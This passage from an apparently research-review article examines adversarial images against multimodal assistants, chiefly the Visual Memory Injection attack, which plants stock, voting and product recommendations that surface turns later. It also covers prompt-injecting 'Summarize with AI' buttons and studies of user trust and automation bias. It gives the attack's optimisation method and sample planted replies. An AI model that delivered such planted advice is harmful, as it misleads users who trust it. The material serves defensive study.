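When the captioning test was repeated on 1,000 pictures, the attack succeeded 64.7% of the time against GPT-4o, 54.4% against GPT-5 and 73.2% against Gemini 2.5, so the results from the smaller sample were roughly right.

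The recommendations matched the target sentence only loosely, judging by their similarity scores. The averages include failures, but even if every failure scored zero, the successful replies averaged no more than about 0.47. If 1 means a full match, most of these replies differed noticeably from the target sentence. Some may have repeated the message without endorsing it, for example by saying that the picture displays the words "Search ICML website". That would puzzle a user who can see no words, and it is weaker than a recommendation from the assistant itself.

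The result for "None of the above" is more convincing. The success rate and the average similarity are almost identical for each model, so nearly every success received the full similarity score. Three weaker methods produced the phrase in at most 3% of cases, so the models don't just give that answer whenever an image is noisy. An attacker can get a short stock answer, nearly word for word, from three of the four commercial models more than half the time.

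Claude 4.5 resisted both targets, much as Claude 3.5 had resisted most of the chosen scenes. The papers do not explain why. These models may be easier to confuse than to steer, since 67% of Claude 3.5's captions were wrong at 16/255 but only 26% described the chosen scene.

None of these four studies tried to make a model output a web address, and their results are weak evidence about whether that would work. A model is less likely to produce an unfamiliar address than "None of the above", which is a natural reply to a test question. Bailey and colleagues did get LLaVA to output an exact address, but they could adjust the pixels using LLaVA's own token probabilities, and a transfer attack gets no such guidance from the closed model. Writing the address in the image looks more promising because a model can copy the letters it reads. Every character would have to be legible to the model, but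 the text would have to be too faint for the user to notice.

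## Images that leave the assistant's ordinary answers intact

If an image produces the same sentence whatever the user types, like Bailey and colleagues' image with the malware.com address, the user will soon notice something is wrong. Someone who asked for a recipe and then for help with an email would read the same advertisement twice. An attacker can instead tie the sentence to one expected question, but the attacker can't control whether the user asks that question straight after uploading the picture, as the attack then requires.

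In February 2026, Schlarmann and Hein published an attack called Visual Memory Injection that avoids both problems. A user uploads a striking photograph, asks what place it shows and gets the right answer. The conversation moves on to email, cooking or holidays, and the assistant stays helpful. When the user later asks which shares to buy, the model tells them to immediately buy shares in GameStop, an American video-game retailer.

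### How a picture affects an answer many questions later

A chatbot's answer depends on the whole conversation, and an uploaded picture usually remains part of the conversation until the end. The numbers that represent the picture therefore influence every later answer, even when the question is unrelated to the picture. The "memory" in the attack's name refers only to this persistence. The attack does not need the assistant to store anything outside the conversation, and a new chat without the picture is unaffected.

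The attacker searches for pixel changes that meet two demands at once. The model should answer the user's first question normally, and it should give the planted reply when the trigger question comes up later. In symbols, the search is

max over *x′* of log *p*(*y*₁ | *t*₁, *x′*) + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *c*, *t*ₙ, *x′*), subject to ‖*x′* − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here *x* is the original picture and *x′* is the altered one. The first question is *t*₁, and its normal answer is *y*₁. The trigger question is *t*ₙ, and the planted reply is *y*ₙ. Everything the user and the model wrote before the trigger question is *c*. The budget is ε, as before.

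Adding the two logarithms penalizes images that make one response likely at the expense of the other. If the normal answer and the planted reply each have a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.21. If the planted reply's probability rises to 0.99 while the normal answer's falls to 0.01, the sum is about −4.6, which is much worse.

Schlarmann and Hein call the first term benign anchoring. The normal answer is the model's own caption of the unaltered version for an everyday photograph, and a sentence giving the correct name and city for a landmark. No term covers the answers between the first question and the trigger, so the attack depends on those staying normal on their own.

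The attacker also doesn't know whether the trigger question will come second or twentieth, so the search varies the length of the conversation, a technique called context-cycling. It starts with only the first turn (one question and its answer) before the trigger. After a fixed number of steps it adds another turn, and it keeps doing so until the conversation has eight. Then it returns to the shortest version and repeats. The answers before the trigger are ones the model gives when nobody is attacking it.

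### Three models and four planted recommendations

Schlarmann and Hein attacked three open models with 8.3 to 8.8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5). They used 20 everyday photographs from COCO and 20 of striking but lesser-known landmarks, such as the Metropol Parasol in Seville, that a person might well ask an assistant to identify. Each search ran for 2,000 steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

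| Target | Pictures | Trigger | Planted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Landmarks | Asking which stock to buy | "You should buy GameStop (GME) stock immediately." |
| Party | Landmarks | Asking how to vote in a coming election | "You should vote for the National Freedom Party (NFP)." |
| Car | Everyday photographs | Asking for a new car | "I strongly recommend the Apple iCar." |
| Phone | Everyday photographs | Asking for a new phone | "I strongly recommend the Motorola Moto G56." |

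The Apple iCar does not exist, and the Moto G56 came out after Qwen2.5-VL.

The tests put up to 25 other questions between the first question and the trigger, for a total of up to 27 turns. One set of 25 mixed questions included the six that the search had used as filler. A second mixed set and a set about planning a holiday in Greece or Thailand were entirely new. The models wrote new answers at every turn, with some randomness in their wording, as chatbots normally do.

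An attack counts as successful only if the planted message appears after the trigger question and in none of the earlier answers. A program checks this by looking for keywords. For the stock target, the final reply must contain "GameStop" and must not name an alternative such as Nvidia or advise against buying. The earlier answers must contain neither "GameStop" nor its ticker symbol, GME. The rule may miss some real successes, because a final reply that recommended GameStop but mentioned Apple in passing would count as a failure.

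### What worked, and on which models

Schlarmann and Hein describe their success rates as substantial but plot them as curves, without printed percentages. The attack worked on at least some pictures for every combination of model and target. It still worked when more than 10,000 tokens of conversation separated the picture from the trigger. Rewording both the first question and the trigger question lowered the rates slightly. Qwen3-VL generally resisted the attack better than the older Qwen2.5-VL, though one pair of models is too little to show that newer models are safer.

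These rates are also imprecise, with only 20 pictures per target. If ten succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Promptfoo's *Visual Memory Multi-Turn Manipulation*, an entry in a software vendor's catalogue of attacks, lists no independent reproduction of the results.

Schlarmann and Hein tested which parts of the method mattered by building the attack up in stages against Qwen3-VL, with the GameStop reply as the target. The simplest version resembled their 2023 attack, with one question and one target sentence, and it failed almost completely after the first turn. The planted sentence sometimes appeared in reply to the trigger question, but it also appeared in unrelated answers more often than with any other version.

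Adding the normal first answer greatly reduced the leaks but helped only in very short conversations. Adding eight filler turns helped considerably at all lengths, and varying the number of turns worked best, especially later in the conversation.

Increasing the search from 500 steps to 2,000 raised the success rate at nearly every length, but 8,000 steps brought no consistent gain and did worse on the holiday conversation. In the 2023 experiment, 5,000 steps had worked far better than 500, but that attack only had to succeed with a fixed prompt. Here, a very long search seems to fit the image too closely to the filler questions.

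The attack needs the weights of the model it targets, or of a closely related one. Many companies and research groups fine-tune a public model, meaning they train it further for their own purposes. Schlarmann and Hein used Qwen3-VL to compute manipulated images and tested them on two fine-tuned versions of it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. With the GameStop target, the success rates were similar to those on Qwen3-VL. Keeping a fine-tuned model secret may therefore give a company little protection if attackers can guess which public model the company started from.

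This does not extend to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Schlarmann and Hein call attacks on models available only through an API an open challenge. They also allowed only one picture in each conversation, whereas a real user might upload several.

### Selective images built for privacy

Research on protecting privacy provides separate evidence that a picture can change some of a model's answers and leave others alone. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) wanted people to be able to post photographs that a model would describe in general terms without revealing private details. The model should answer "Unknown" when asked how old the woman in a picture is, but answer as usual when asked whether there is a building in it. They call such pictures prompt-adapted, or ProAda.

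Most steps of their search push the model towards answering "Unknown" to private questions, and every ninth step also pulls its answers to general questions back towards the originals. To make the effect hold for other wordings, the search also alters the numbers that represent each private question to make "Unknown" less likely, so that the image has to overcome a harder version. A simple classifier rejects any alteration that turns the question into a harmless one.

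Bai and colleagues tested 200 photographs at a budget of 16/255 on BLIP-2, an open model from 2023. The model replied "Unknown" to 93.0% of private questions, and 92.4% of its general answers stayed very close to the originals. The search had used only a fifth of the private questions and a twentieth of the general ones. An earlier method that attacked the private questions without protecting the general answers produced "Unknown" for 91.3% of the private questions but kept only 55.3% of the general answers. This supports Schlarmann and Hein's finding with benign anchoring that normal behaviour is preserved much better when the search explicitly optimises for it.

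Images computed on LLaVA-1.5 and tested on the same model were less selective. The model answered "Unknown" to 98.3% of private questions, but only 77.6% of its general answers were preserved.

The choice of target reply also mattered. On BLIP-2, the search succeeded for 98.5% of private questions when the target was "I am sorry", but for only 35.5% when it was "metaphor". Length does not explain this difference, since the experiments with longer sentences suggested that shorter targets are easier.

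The images had much less effect on models they were not computed on. The middle column of the table below counts any change to the answer, not only a change to "Unknown".

| Model | Private questions with a changed answer | General answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (used in the search) | 93.1% | 92.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 53.8% | 98.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 37.3% | 86.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.4% | 96.8% |

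InstructBLIP answered "Unknown" to only 9.6% of private questions, and the best of five techniques for improving transfer raised this to 17.3%. The high figures in the last column mean little for models that the picture hardly affected. Someone who relied on such a picture for privacy would be poorly protected against an unknown model, and a fraudster's picture would be similarly unreliable.

Ordinary image processing weakened the effect too. Rotating the pictures lowered BLIP-2's rate of "Unknown" answers from 93.0% to 62.0%, and milder changes, such as a shift in brightness, lowered it to between 80% and 82%. Between 79% and 80% of general answers remained intact after each of these changes, so processing a picture can both weaken the manipulation and expose it.

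### Choosing which pictures to post

Like Zhang and colleagues, Schlarmann and Hein expect attackers to test their pictures and post only the ones that work. If one picture in ten worked, an attacker who made 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one that worked, and an attacker who made 44 would have about a 99% chance. The average success rate therefore mostly determines how much work the attacker has to do.

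The danger to users depends on how reliably the attacker's chosen picture works in conversations the attacker did not test, which an average success rate across pictures cannot show. A 50% average could mean that half the pictures always work and the rest never do, or that every picture works half the time. The first case is much better for the attacker, because a few tests would identify the pictures that work. In the second case, a picture that passed its test would still fail on half the users it targeted.

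In the staged experiment, pictures that leaked the planted message into unrelated answers usually did so early in the conversation, so a short screening test would catch most of them. The attacker would also want to test the copy that other people will download, after any resizing or compression. The experiments used small pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which were not sent through a social network.

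Even a picture that works every time has no effect until someone asks the trigger question in the same conversation, while the picture is still part of it. Few people who want to identify a monument will go on to ask for stock advice. An attacker could choose a closer match, such as a photograph of a beach and a question about hotels, but the experiments paired pictures with unrelated topics. They also planted recommendations, not web addresses. Bailey and colleagues' result with a fixed address suggests that a delayed link might work on an open model, but none of the studies described here has shown this.

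### Would anyone believe the planted reply?

Schlarmann and Hein plausibly argue that good behaviour earlier in the conversation makes the planted reply hard to detect. A user who has just had twenty useful answers has little reason to connect a stock tip with a holiday photograph from half an hour ago, and nothing in the reply refers to the picture. The models also gave their own reasons for the planted claims. Qwen2.5-VL listed many specifications for the Moto G56, most of which Schlarmann and Hein found to be false. In one conversation, Qwen3-VL followed its GameStop recommendation with a warning about volatility and advice to consult a financial adviser, as a careful assistant would.

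Other published examples are less convincing. In one, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 said it had bought GameStop shares for itself earlier that day. In another, it urged the user to join a fight against the "evil institution" of short selling. Qwen3-VL once recommended an Apple iMac as the user's new car, then explained that an iMac is a desktop computer. The paper presents this reply among its successful attacks, although it should count as a failure under the paper's keyword rule.

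Some of the supposedly normal answers are also odd. Qwen2.5-VL's answer to a question about organising an email inbox began with the statement that this was impossible using the picture. In a conversation about affordable holidays, its answer mentioned the Metropol Parasol again. Neither answer contains a forbidden keyword, so the program counts both as clean. A user might dismiss them as the ordinary mistakes of a small model, or might begin to wonder about the photograph.

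In one check, Schlarmann and Hein had four people read conversations from attacks that the program had classed as successful. The participants agreed with the program's verdict every time and described 95.2% of the answers without keywords as helpful. If the remaining 4.8% were spread at random, a conversation with 25 intermediate questions would contain at least one unhelpful answer about 71% of the time.

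The check shows that the program rarely, if ever, classes a failure as a success. It cannot show how many successes the program misses, because the participants saw none of the conversations classed as failures. It also did not test whether participants believed the advice, since a person can recognise that a reply recommends GameStop while thinking the recommendation absurd. Nobody in the study had money to invest or a reason to trust the model, so the claim that users would follow the planted advice remains a conjecture, as it was in 2023.

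Businesses are already trying to plant recommendations in assistants by an easier method than manipulating images. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Finds “Summarize with AI” Prompts Manipulating Chatbot Recommendations* (2026), Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies over 60 days, hidden in website buttons that offer an AI summary of the page. Clicking the button opens an assistant with a ready-made request that includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

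These prompts target the memory that some assistants keep between conversations, so their effect could last longer than a picture's. They also require no access to model weights and no search for pixel changes. Microsoft's count shows that companies want to influence later recommendations enough to try this, but it doesn't measure how often they succeeded. Microsoft also warned that users don't always check an assistant's recommendations as they would a stranger's advice, but gave no measurement to support this.

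## How a record of accuracy leads people to rely on a system

People who supervise automatic equipment often stop checking it once it has worked well for a while, which aviation researchers call complacency. A related fault is automation bias, or accepting a machine's advice instead of looking at the evidence. For example, a pilot might fail to check a gauge because of complacency, or act on a false warning because of automation bias. A person using an assistant can make both mistakes by not looking at the photograph again and then opening a malicious link the assistant provides.

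Relying on a system with a good record can be reasonable, and may show that trust is well calibrated in Lee and See's sense. But Schlarmann and Hein's conjecture holds only if users also extend that trust to a wrong answer.

### Steady performance and missed faults

Some of the earliest experiments on complacency used a simple flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in two experiments and described the results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), appears to describe the first of these experiments.

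Twenty-four adults were each responsible for three tasks at once on a computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to keep the levels right. For the third task, software monitored four gauges and corrected any pointer that strayed from its normal range. Each ten-minute block contained 16 of these faults. If the software missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

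For some participants, the software was equally reliable in every block, catching 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for half of them and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For the remaining participants, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, the people with alternating software caught significantly more of the faults it had missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with steady software stayed low despite the warning at the start. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off to simulate a complete breakdown. People used to steady software then improved but did not catch up.

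Whether the steady software caught 87.5% of the faults or 56.25% made no significant difference. If the groups were equal in size, only six people worked at each level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even so, the result fits poorly with the simple claim that people check a system less the more accurate it is. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that steadiness would matter. They drew on a theory that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view grows stronger each time the device behaves in the same way. On this theory, an assistant that answers well day after day would keep strengthening its users' view of it.

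In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues report that the effect vanished when watching the gauges was people's only job. Participants then caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability stayed constant. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on having something else to do. Someone who asks about a monument while crossing a busy street may be more prone to it than someone who reads the answer at a desk.

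Anyone who looked at the gauge could also see a stray pointer. A second look at an adversarial image, however, may reveal nothing, especially if the caption gives the building a believable but wrong name.

### Accuracy that people hear about and accuracy they see

The people in the flight simulation learned how reliable the software was by working with it for two hours. Users of commercial AI also hear claims about its accuracy. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how such claims and users' own experience with a system affect their trust in it.

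In one experiment, American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, read information about 40 real speed dates and guessed for each whether one person wanted to see the other again. After each guess, the worker saw a machine-learning model's guess and could switch to it. After 20 dates, a screen showed the worker's score so far and the model's.

Yin and colleagues measured reliance partly by how often workers who had disagreed with the model switched to its answer. Workers' self-reported trust in the model followed much the same pattern.

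| Workers | Accuracy the researchers claimed | Model's score at half-time | Effect on reliance in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | No claim, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Higher claims still raised reliance, but less than in the first half |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% | The higher claim raised reliance after a score of 100%, but not detectably after 55% |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Higher scores raised reliance, whichever claim workers had read |

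In the first experiment, all workers saw the same guesses from the model, so the differences in reliance came from a single sentence about its accuracy. That sentence accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often workers switched to the model's guess during the first half, and 1.4% after they had seen the model's score. Paying some workers ten cents for each correct guess made no detectable difference, though Yin and colleagues caution that much higher stakes might.

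The third experiment most closely matches the conjecture. In the second half, all the workers saw the same model guesses about the same dates, and 80% of those guesses were right. Workers who had just seen the model score 100% switched to its answers more often than those who had seen it score 55%. Because both groups saw the same answers, the extra reliance came from the record alone.

But the workers often kept their own answers. In the first experiment, no group switched to the model's answer in more than about 60% of the cases where they had disagreed with it, even when the claimed accuracy was 95%. Anyone who believed that figure should have switched nearly every time. Most people probably think they can judge a date for themselves, whereas a traveller who asks where a monument is has no initial answer to keep.

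Research on AI advice supports that distinction. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, review studies in which people deferred less to AI when they were confident in their own judgement and more when they faced tight deadlines. The effect of risk is harder to predict, because some of the work they cite suggests that people are more willing to use AI when an error would have serious consequences, but also inspect its output more closely. A user might therefore accept a false place name without checking it, yet hesitate before typing a card number into an unfamiliar page.

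### When errors cost trust

This trust can be fragile. Yin and colleagues summarise experiments by Dzindolet, Dietvorst and their collaborators in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it predicted better than people did. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Yin and colleagues also describe an experiment in a simulated factory, where people's trust settled at a level related to the system's real accuracy, but failures affected trust more than successes did.

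This seems to conflict with the speed-dating results. A model that scored 80% halfway through had made four mistakes in 20 guesses, yet workers who had done worse themselves tended to follow it more afterwards. The exception was a model that scored far below its claimed accuracy. One possible explanation is that the workers saw only a total and never learned which guesses were wrong, which may discourage reliance less than seeing one glaring mistake.

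Only errors that people notice can lower their trust in this way, and they miss many. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an experiment in which blind people used a prototype to identify common foods and noticed only half of its errors, even after several attempts. This may be because the packages had similar shapes and sizes. If an assistant is wrong about ten pictures in a hundred and its user notices half the mistakes, it will seem 95% accurate when it is really 90% accurate. Unlike the speed-dating workers, who got the true score from the researchers, the user of an assistant gets no score for the pictures they have uploaded.

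People can also distrust a system for poor reasons. *It's trained by non-disabled people* notes that delays may make blind users think a captioning tool is inaccurate when the model is working properly. Yin and colleagues describe experiments by Yeomans and colleagues in which people trusted a system's joke recommendations less than human ones, even though the system was better at predicting what they would find funny.

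Logg and colleagues found the reverse for predictions of music popularity and romantic matches, where people trusted advice more if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. That preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. Naming a monument has a right answer, so it seems closer to these predictions than to taste in jokes, but the experiments did not include a task like it.

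All these systems made ordinary mistakes, and security researchers have seldom tested how people respond to mistakes caused by an attacker. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and judged that only nine dealt meaningfully with trust, decision-making or other human topics. They filtered the list by keyword and by an automatic comparison of abstracts before checking by hand, so they may have missed some.

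Fan and colleagues argue that users check less carefully after a few accurate answers, so a serious error can pass unnoticed. Their evidence for how an attacker could exploit this comes from simulations, not from tests on people. The speed-dating experiments support the more general point that a good record makes people rely more on later answers, but they cannot show how much people would still rely on those answers if someone had planted one of them.

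### Wrong captions that blind users explained away

Studies of blind people offer closer evidence because they test captions with people who cannot check them against the picture. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 posts with pictures captioned by Microsoft's software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned the participants that some captions would be wrong and explained that opening phrases such as "I'm not really sure but I think" showed how confident the software was.

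The participants nevertheless believed many of the wrong captions. When a caption did not fit its post, they usually looked for a story that connected the two. In one post, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people might say "our best days are behind us" and called for proving them wrong. The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption, which began with a low-confidence warning, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reasoned that the skateboarder must be an older man, which would explain the message.

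Another post paired the question of why Italy was not kinder to gay people with a picture of two copies of Michelangelo's David. The caption mentioned a person with a tennis racquet. One participant guessed the player might be gay. Another was willing to believe the racquet was really a badminton racquet or a beach ball, but did not consider that the whole caption might be wrong.

How much people said they trusted captions did not reliably predict how they treated a particular one. The participant who imagined an older skateboarder said that she only half trusted captions and always checked a picture with her daughter before sharing it. Yet she also said she would probably have shared the Clinton photograph, thinking it showed a skateboarder, though the researchers did not observe her doing so. Another participant felt she had no choice but to trust the captions, because she had nothing to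 compare them with.

MacLeod and colleagues ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users. Each read ten posts with captions and gave the captions an average trust rating of 3.9 out of 5. Four captions fitted their posts badly and were at least partly wrong. On a three-point scale, average trust in these was 1.9, compared with 2.0 for the four that fitted well.

The difference is statistically significant but small, which suggests that an obvious mismatch did little to lower trust. The three-point score is also rough, because it came from the reasons people gave for wanting or not wanting more information about a picture.

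Some participants read a warning that gave the likelihood that each caption was right, and others read one that gave the likelihood that it was wrong. For captions that fitted the post badly, trust averaged 2.0 with the first wording and 1.8 with the second. The wording made no difference to trust in captions that fitted well, which matters because some of those were wrong too. One described two otters as a swimming bear, and nothing in the post, which asked for wildlife photographs, would have revealed the mistake.

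Users could not rely on the stated confidence either. The software described an alligator on a golf course as a horse on a green field, with 98% confidence.

The software made all these mistakes by accident, and nobody had chosen the words to persuade anyone. An attacker would have good reason to choose the bear over the skateboarder, because the bear fits its surroundings.

### How blind people check newer assistants

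Captions from 2017 were a single short sentence, and many began by expressing doubt, whereas today's assistants write fluent paragraphs. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) tested whether 15 blind and low-vision people who already used AI descriptions could identify the unreliable parts of such text. The study used descriptions by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet of nine pictures, chosen as likely to cause errors because they were blurred, ambiguous or hard to interpret.

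Each participant had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable. When given a single description, they reported an average of 0.53 unreliable claims and rated the description 5.78 out of 7 for reliability. Across the 45 trials, they reported 24 claims, of which seven were false and 11 were speculation that the picture could not confirm. They wrongly suspected five others. The researchers had told participants to look for problems, an instruction that users of an ordinary assistant don't get.

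Before the test, the same participants had rated AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7, lower than they later rated individual descriptions of deliberately difficult pictures. The two ratings came from separate questionnaires, so the comparison is loose, but the woman who would have shared the skateboarder was also cautious in general and yet trusted a particular caption.

In 13 of the 24 cases of doubt, the participant complained that the description lacked detail. Five complaints were about hesitant or suggestive wording, and four were based on earlier experience with such tools. A false description that was long, specific and confident would have avoided most of these complaints.

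When participants had nine descriptions of the same picture, three from each model, they reported 2.24 unreliable claims on average, nearly always because the descriptions disagreed. Nine descriptions also contain more claims to question, so disagreement may not explain the whole increase. Developers have released newer models since this study. Fewer ordinary errors would help blind users, but would also give them less practice noticing errors and a better record to trust.

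Blind people have developed ways of checking captions. Chen and colleagues describe users who take another photograph from a different angle, run a picture through several apps or use their other senses. Some notice when a caption names an object that seems out of place, such as an accordion in a kitchen. When accuracy matters, they often ask a sighted person. These checks take time, and a sighted person is not always available.

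Users' own checks offer far from complete protection. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) reviews research in which blind users had many ways of checking AI output but still found errors hard to detect. Some treated AI as more authoritative and reliable than it was. In another study it describes, blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored a picture by touch, in several layers, than when they read a caption.

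Most of these methods work best on things within reach. Someone who doubts the description of a medicine box can photograph it again or hand it to a neighbour. They can't retake a photograph that a stranger has posted online or touch what it shows, so they have to rely on a second app or a sighted helper. The helper would see at once if a caption called a bus a giraffe, but probably could not confirm the name of an obscure monument or tell whether a web address was genuine.

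Sighted users have the same difficulty when they ask about something they do not recognise. The traveller can see a monument in the photograph, but asked the assistant because they could not name it. They can check the name it gives little better than a blind user could, so some of the findings about blind users may also apply to sighted users.

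## Why trust that fits average accuracy fails under attack

Suppose the traveller knows exactly how often their assistant is right about photographs and trusts it to that degree. This trust is well calibrated by Lee and See's definition, but it offers almost no protection against an adversarial image, because the assistant's accuracy on thousands of ordinary pictures is very weak evidence of its accuracy on the rare one that an attacker has prepared.

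### How rare attacks disappear into a good average

In an example with invented numbers, an assistant describes 98% of clean images correctly. Attackers have manipulated one in every 10,000 uploaded images to make the assistant output a malicious link, and they succeed 90% of the time. When they fail, the assistant describes the image as it would a clean one. One in every 5,000 captions of clean images contains a link, and all of those links are harmless.

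| Per million images | Number | Correct captions | Captions with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 999,900 | 979,902 | about 200 |
| Manipulated | 100 | about 10 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 979,912 | about 290 |

The assistant's overall accuracy is 97.99%, less than a hundredth of a percentage point below its accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy on manipulated images is about 10%. Users are unlikely to learn of the danger from experience, because someone who uploads 1,000 images will see about 20 ordinary mistakes but has less than a 9% chance of meeting a successful attack. To lower overall accuracy by one percentage point, attackers would have to manipulate about one image in 88, more than 100 times as many as in the example.

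A link in the caption changes the odds completely. Of the 290 captions with a link, 90 are malicious, or 31%. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(malicious | link) = (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.0002) ≈ 0.31.

Before the user reads the caption, the risk of an attack is about 1 in 11,000. If the caption contains a link, the risk rises to nearly 1 in 3, but a user who judges by the assistant's past accuracy will still think the answer is 98% likely to be safe.

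The 31% figure depends on how common harmless links are compared with malicious ones. It would fall to 4.3% if ten times as many clean captions contained links, or if attackers manipulated a tenth as many images. It would be lower still for an assistant that searches the web and routinely cites pages. Each link would be less suspicious, but users would also be more used to clicking on them.

The source of the picture matters too. Suppose users found a tenth of the uploaded pictures online and took the rest themselves, and all the manipulated images are among the found ones. If harmless links are equally common in both groups, the found pictures produce about 20 harmless links and 90 malicious ones, so about 82% of their links are malicious, while users' own photographs produce no malicious links. The assistant therefore deserves much less trust with found pictures than with users' own photographs,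 a difference its overall record doesn't show.

A false claim gives the user no such clue. If the attackers planted wrong place names instead of links, a million images would produce about 20,000 ordinary mistakes and 90 planted ones. A user who noticed a wrong name and assumed it was an ordinary mistake would be right more than 99% of the time, so hardly anyone would have reason to suspect or report an attack.

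### How trust might change after an attack

People revise their trust as they go, although the example treats it as fixed. In their 2025 paper *Position*, Fan and colleagues propose a mathematical model of how an attacker could exploit this. They had few earlier studies to build on. Their search found nine relevant papers, of which they classed four as addressing trust in AI and none as addressing how trust affects decisions.

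In their model, a user scores the assistant's performance after each task and updates a number that represents their reliance on it. Without the terms for self-confidence, risk, complexity and time pressure, which Fan and colleagues leave out when they analyse timing, the rule is

new reliance = *α* × old reliance + (1 − *α*) × latest score.

The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, determines how much past reliance counts. If reliance is at or above a threshold, the user accepts the assistant's next answer; otherwise, they use their own. Suppose a user's reliance is 0.8, the threshold is 0.7 and *α* is 0.2. An attack that gives the assistant a score of 0.3 lowers the user's reliance to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, and the user stops deferring to the assistant.

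Fan and colleagues then ask when an attacker should strike in a series of tasks. Suppose there are ten tasks. Suppose also that the user loses 1 from a successful attack, 0.2 on average from accepting the model's ordinary answer, because the model is sometimes wrong, and 0.1 from relying on their own judgement. These losses are invented, but the formulas come from the paper.

| Tasks attacked | Total cost divided by ten tasks | Average cost |
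|---|---|---|
| First | (1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 | 0.19 |
| Last | (9 × 0.2 + 1) / 10 | 0.28 |
| First two | (1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 | 0.19 |
| Last two | (8 × 0.2 + 1 + 0.1) / 10 | 0.27 |
| First and last, if the user defers again from the fifth task | (1 + 3 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.2 + 1) / 10 | 0.33 |

A single attack succeeds once whether it comes early or late, so the late attack's extra loss of 0.09 comes entirely from the other nine tasks. After an early attack, the user works alone and makes fewer mistakes than the model would have, whereas before a late one they accept the model's ordinary errors. If the model's average loss were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the order would reverse, with a loss of about 0.12 for a late attack and still 0.19 for an early one. That may be closer to the traveller's situation, since people ask an assistant to name a monument because they would do worse themselves. A fraudster who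 wants one click gains the same from either timing.

An attacker who can strike twice does better by spacing the attacks out. The user stops deferring to the assistant after the first attack, so an immediate second one fails. If the assistant gives good answers in between, the user can come to trust it again, and both attacks can succeed.

However, the formulas treat recovery inconsistently. After a single early attack, the user never returns to the assistant, despite nine tasks without another attack. When a second attack comes at the end, the user does return. If the user also returned at the fifth task in the single-attack case, the loss from an early attack would be 0.25, and the gap between early and late attacks would shrink to 0.03.

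Fan and colleagues also simulated ten tasks, with a model that was right 80% of the time and a simulated person who was right 90% of the time. Two attacks did the most damage, and further attacks added nothing or reduced it. The attacker did best by striking at the beginning and the end, and worst by striking twice in a row. The damage was greater when the simulated person deferred easily to the model, and it depended more on that person's accuracy than on the model's.

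These results follow from settings that Fan and colleagues chose. The formulas assume that past experience has little weight, but the simulations set that weight at 0.8. With that weight, an attack scored at 0.3 would, under the update rule alone, lower reliance from 0.8 to 0.70, exactly the threshold, and the user would keep deferring. The rule also weights good and bad experiences equally, although the paper cites research showing that bad ones count for more.

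The model's main limitation here is its assumption that the user learns that something went wrong. A believable false caption would get a good score, so the user's reliance would stay the same or rise.

### Trust in wrong answers that come with good explanations

The same three researchers have since tested how people respond to wrong answers deliberately made persuasive. Their experiment, published in February 2026 as *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan), recruited 205 people from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw 40 questions from a standard test of academic knowledge, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what that trust was based on.

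A language model wrote the explanations, including those for wrong answers. The researchers varied the kind of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout, and discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy, as an attacker presumably would.

Participants said they based their trust rating on the explanation about 65% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be chance. When participants drew on their own knowledge instead, they were more likely to recognise a mistake, and trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all the questions, participants rated right answers about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, so they did tell them apart to some extent.

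They did so mainly when the question was easy.

| Type of question | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
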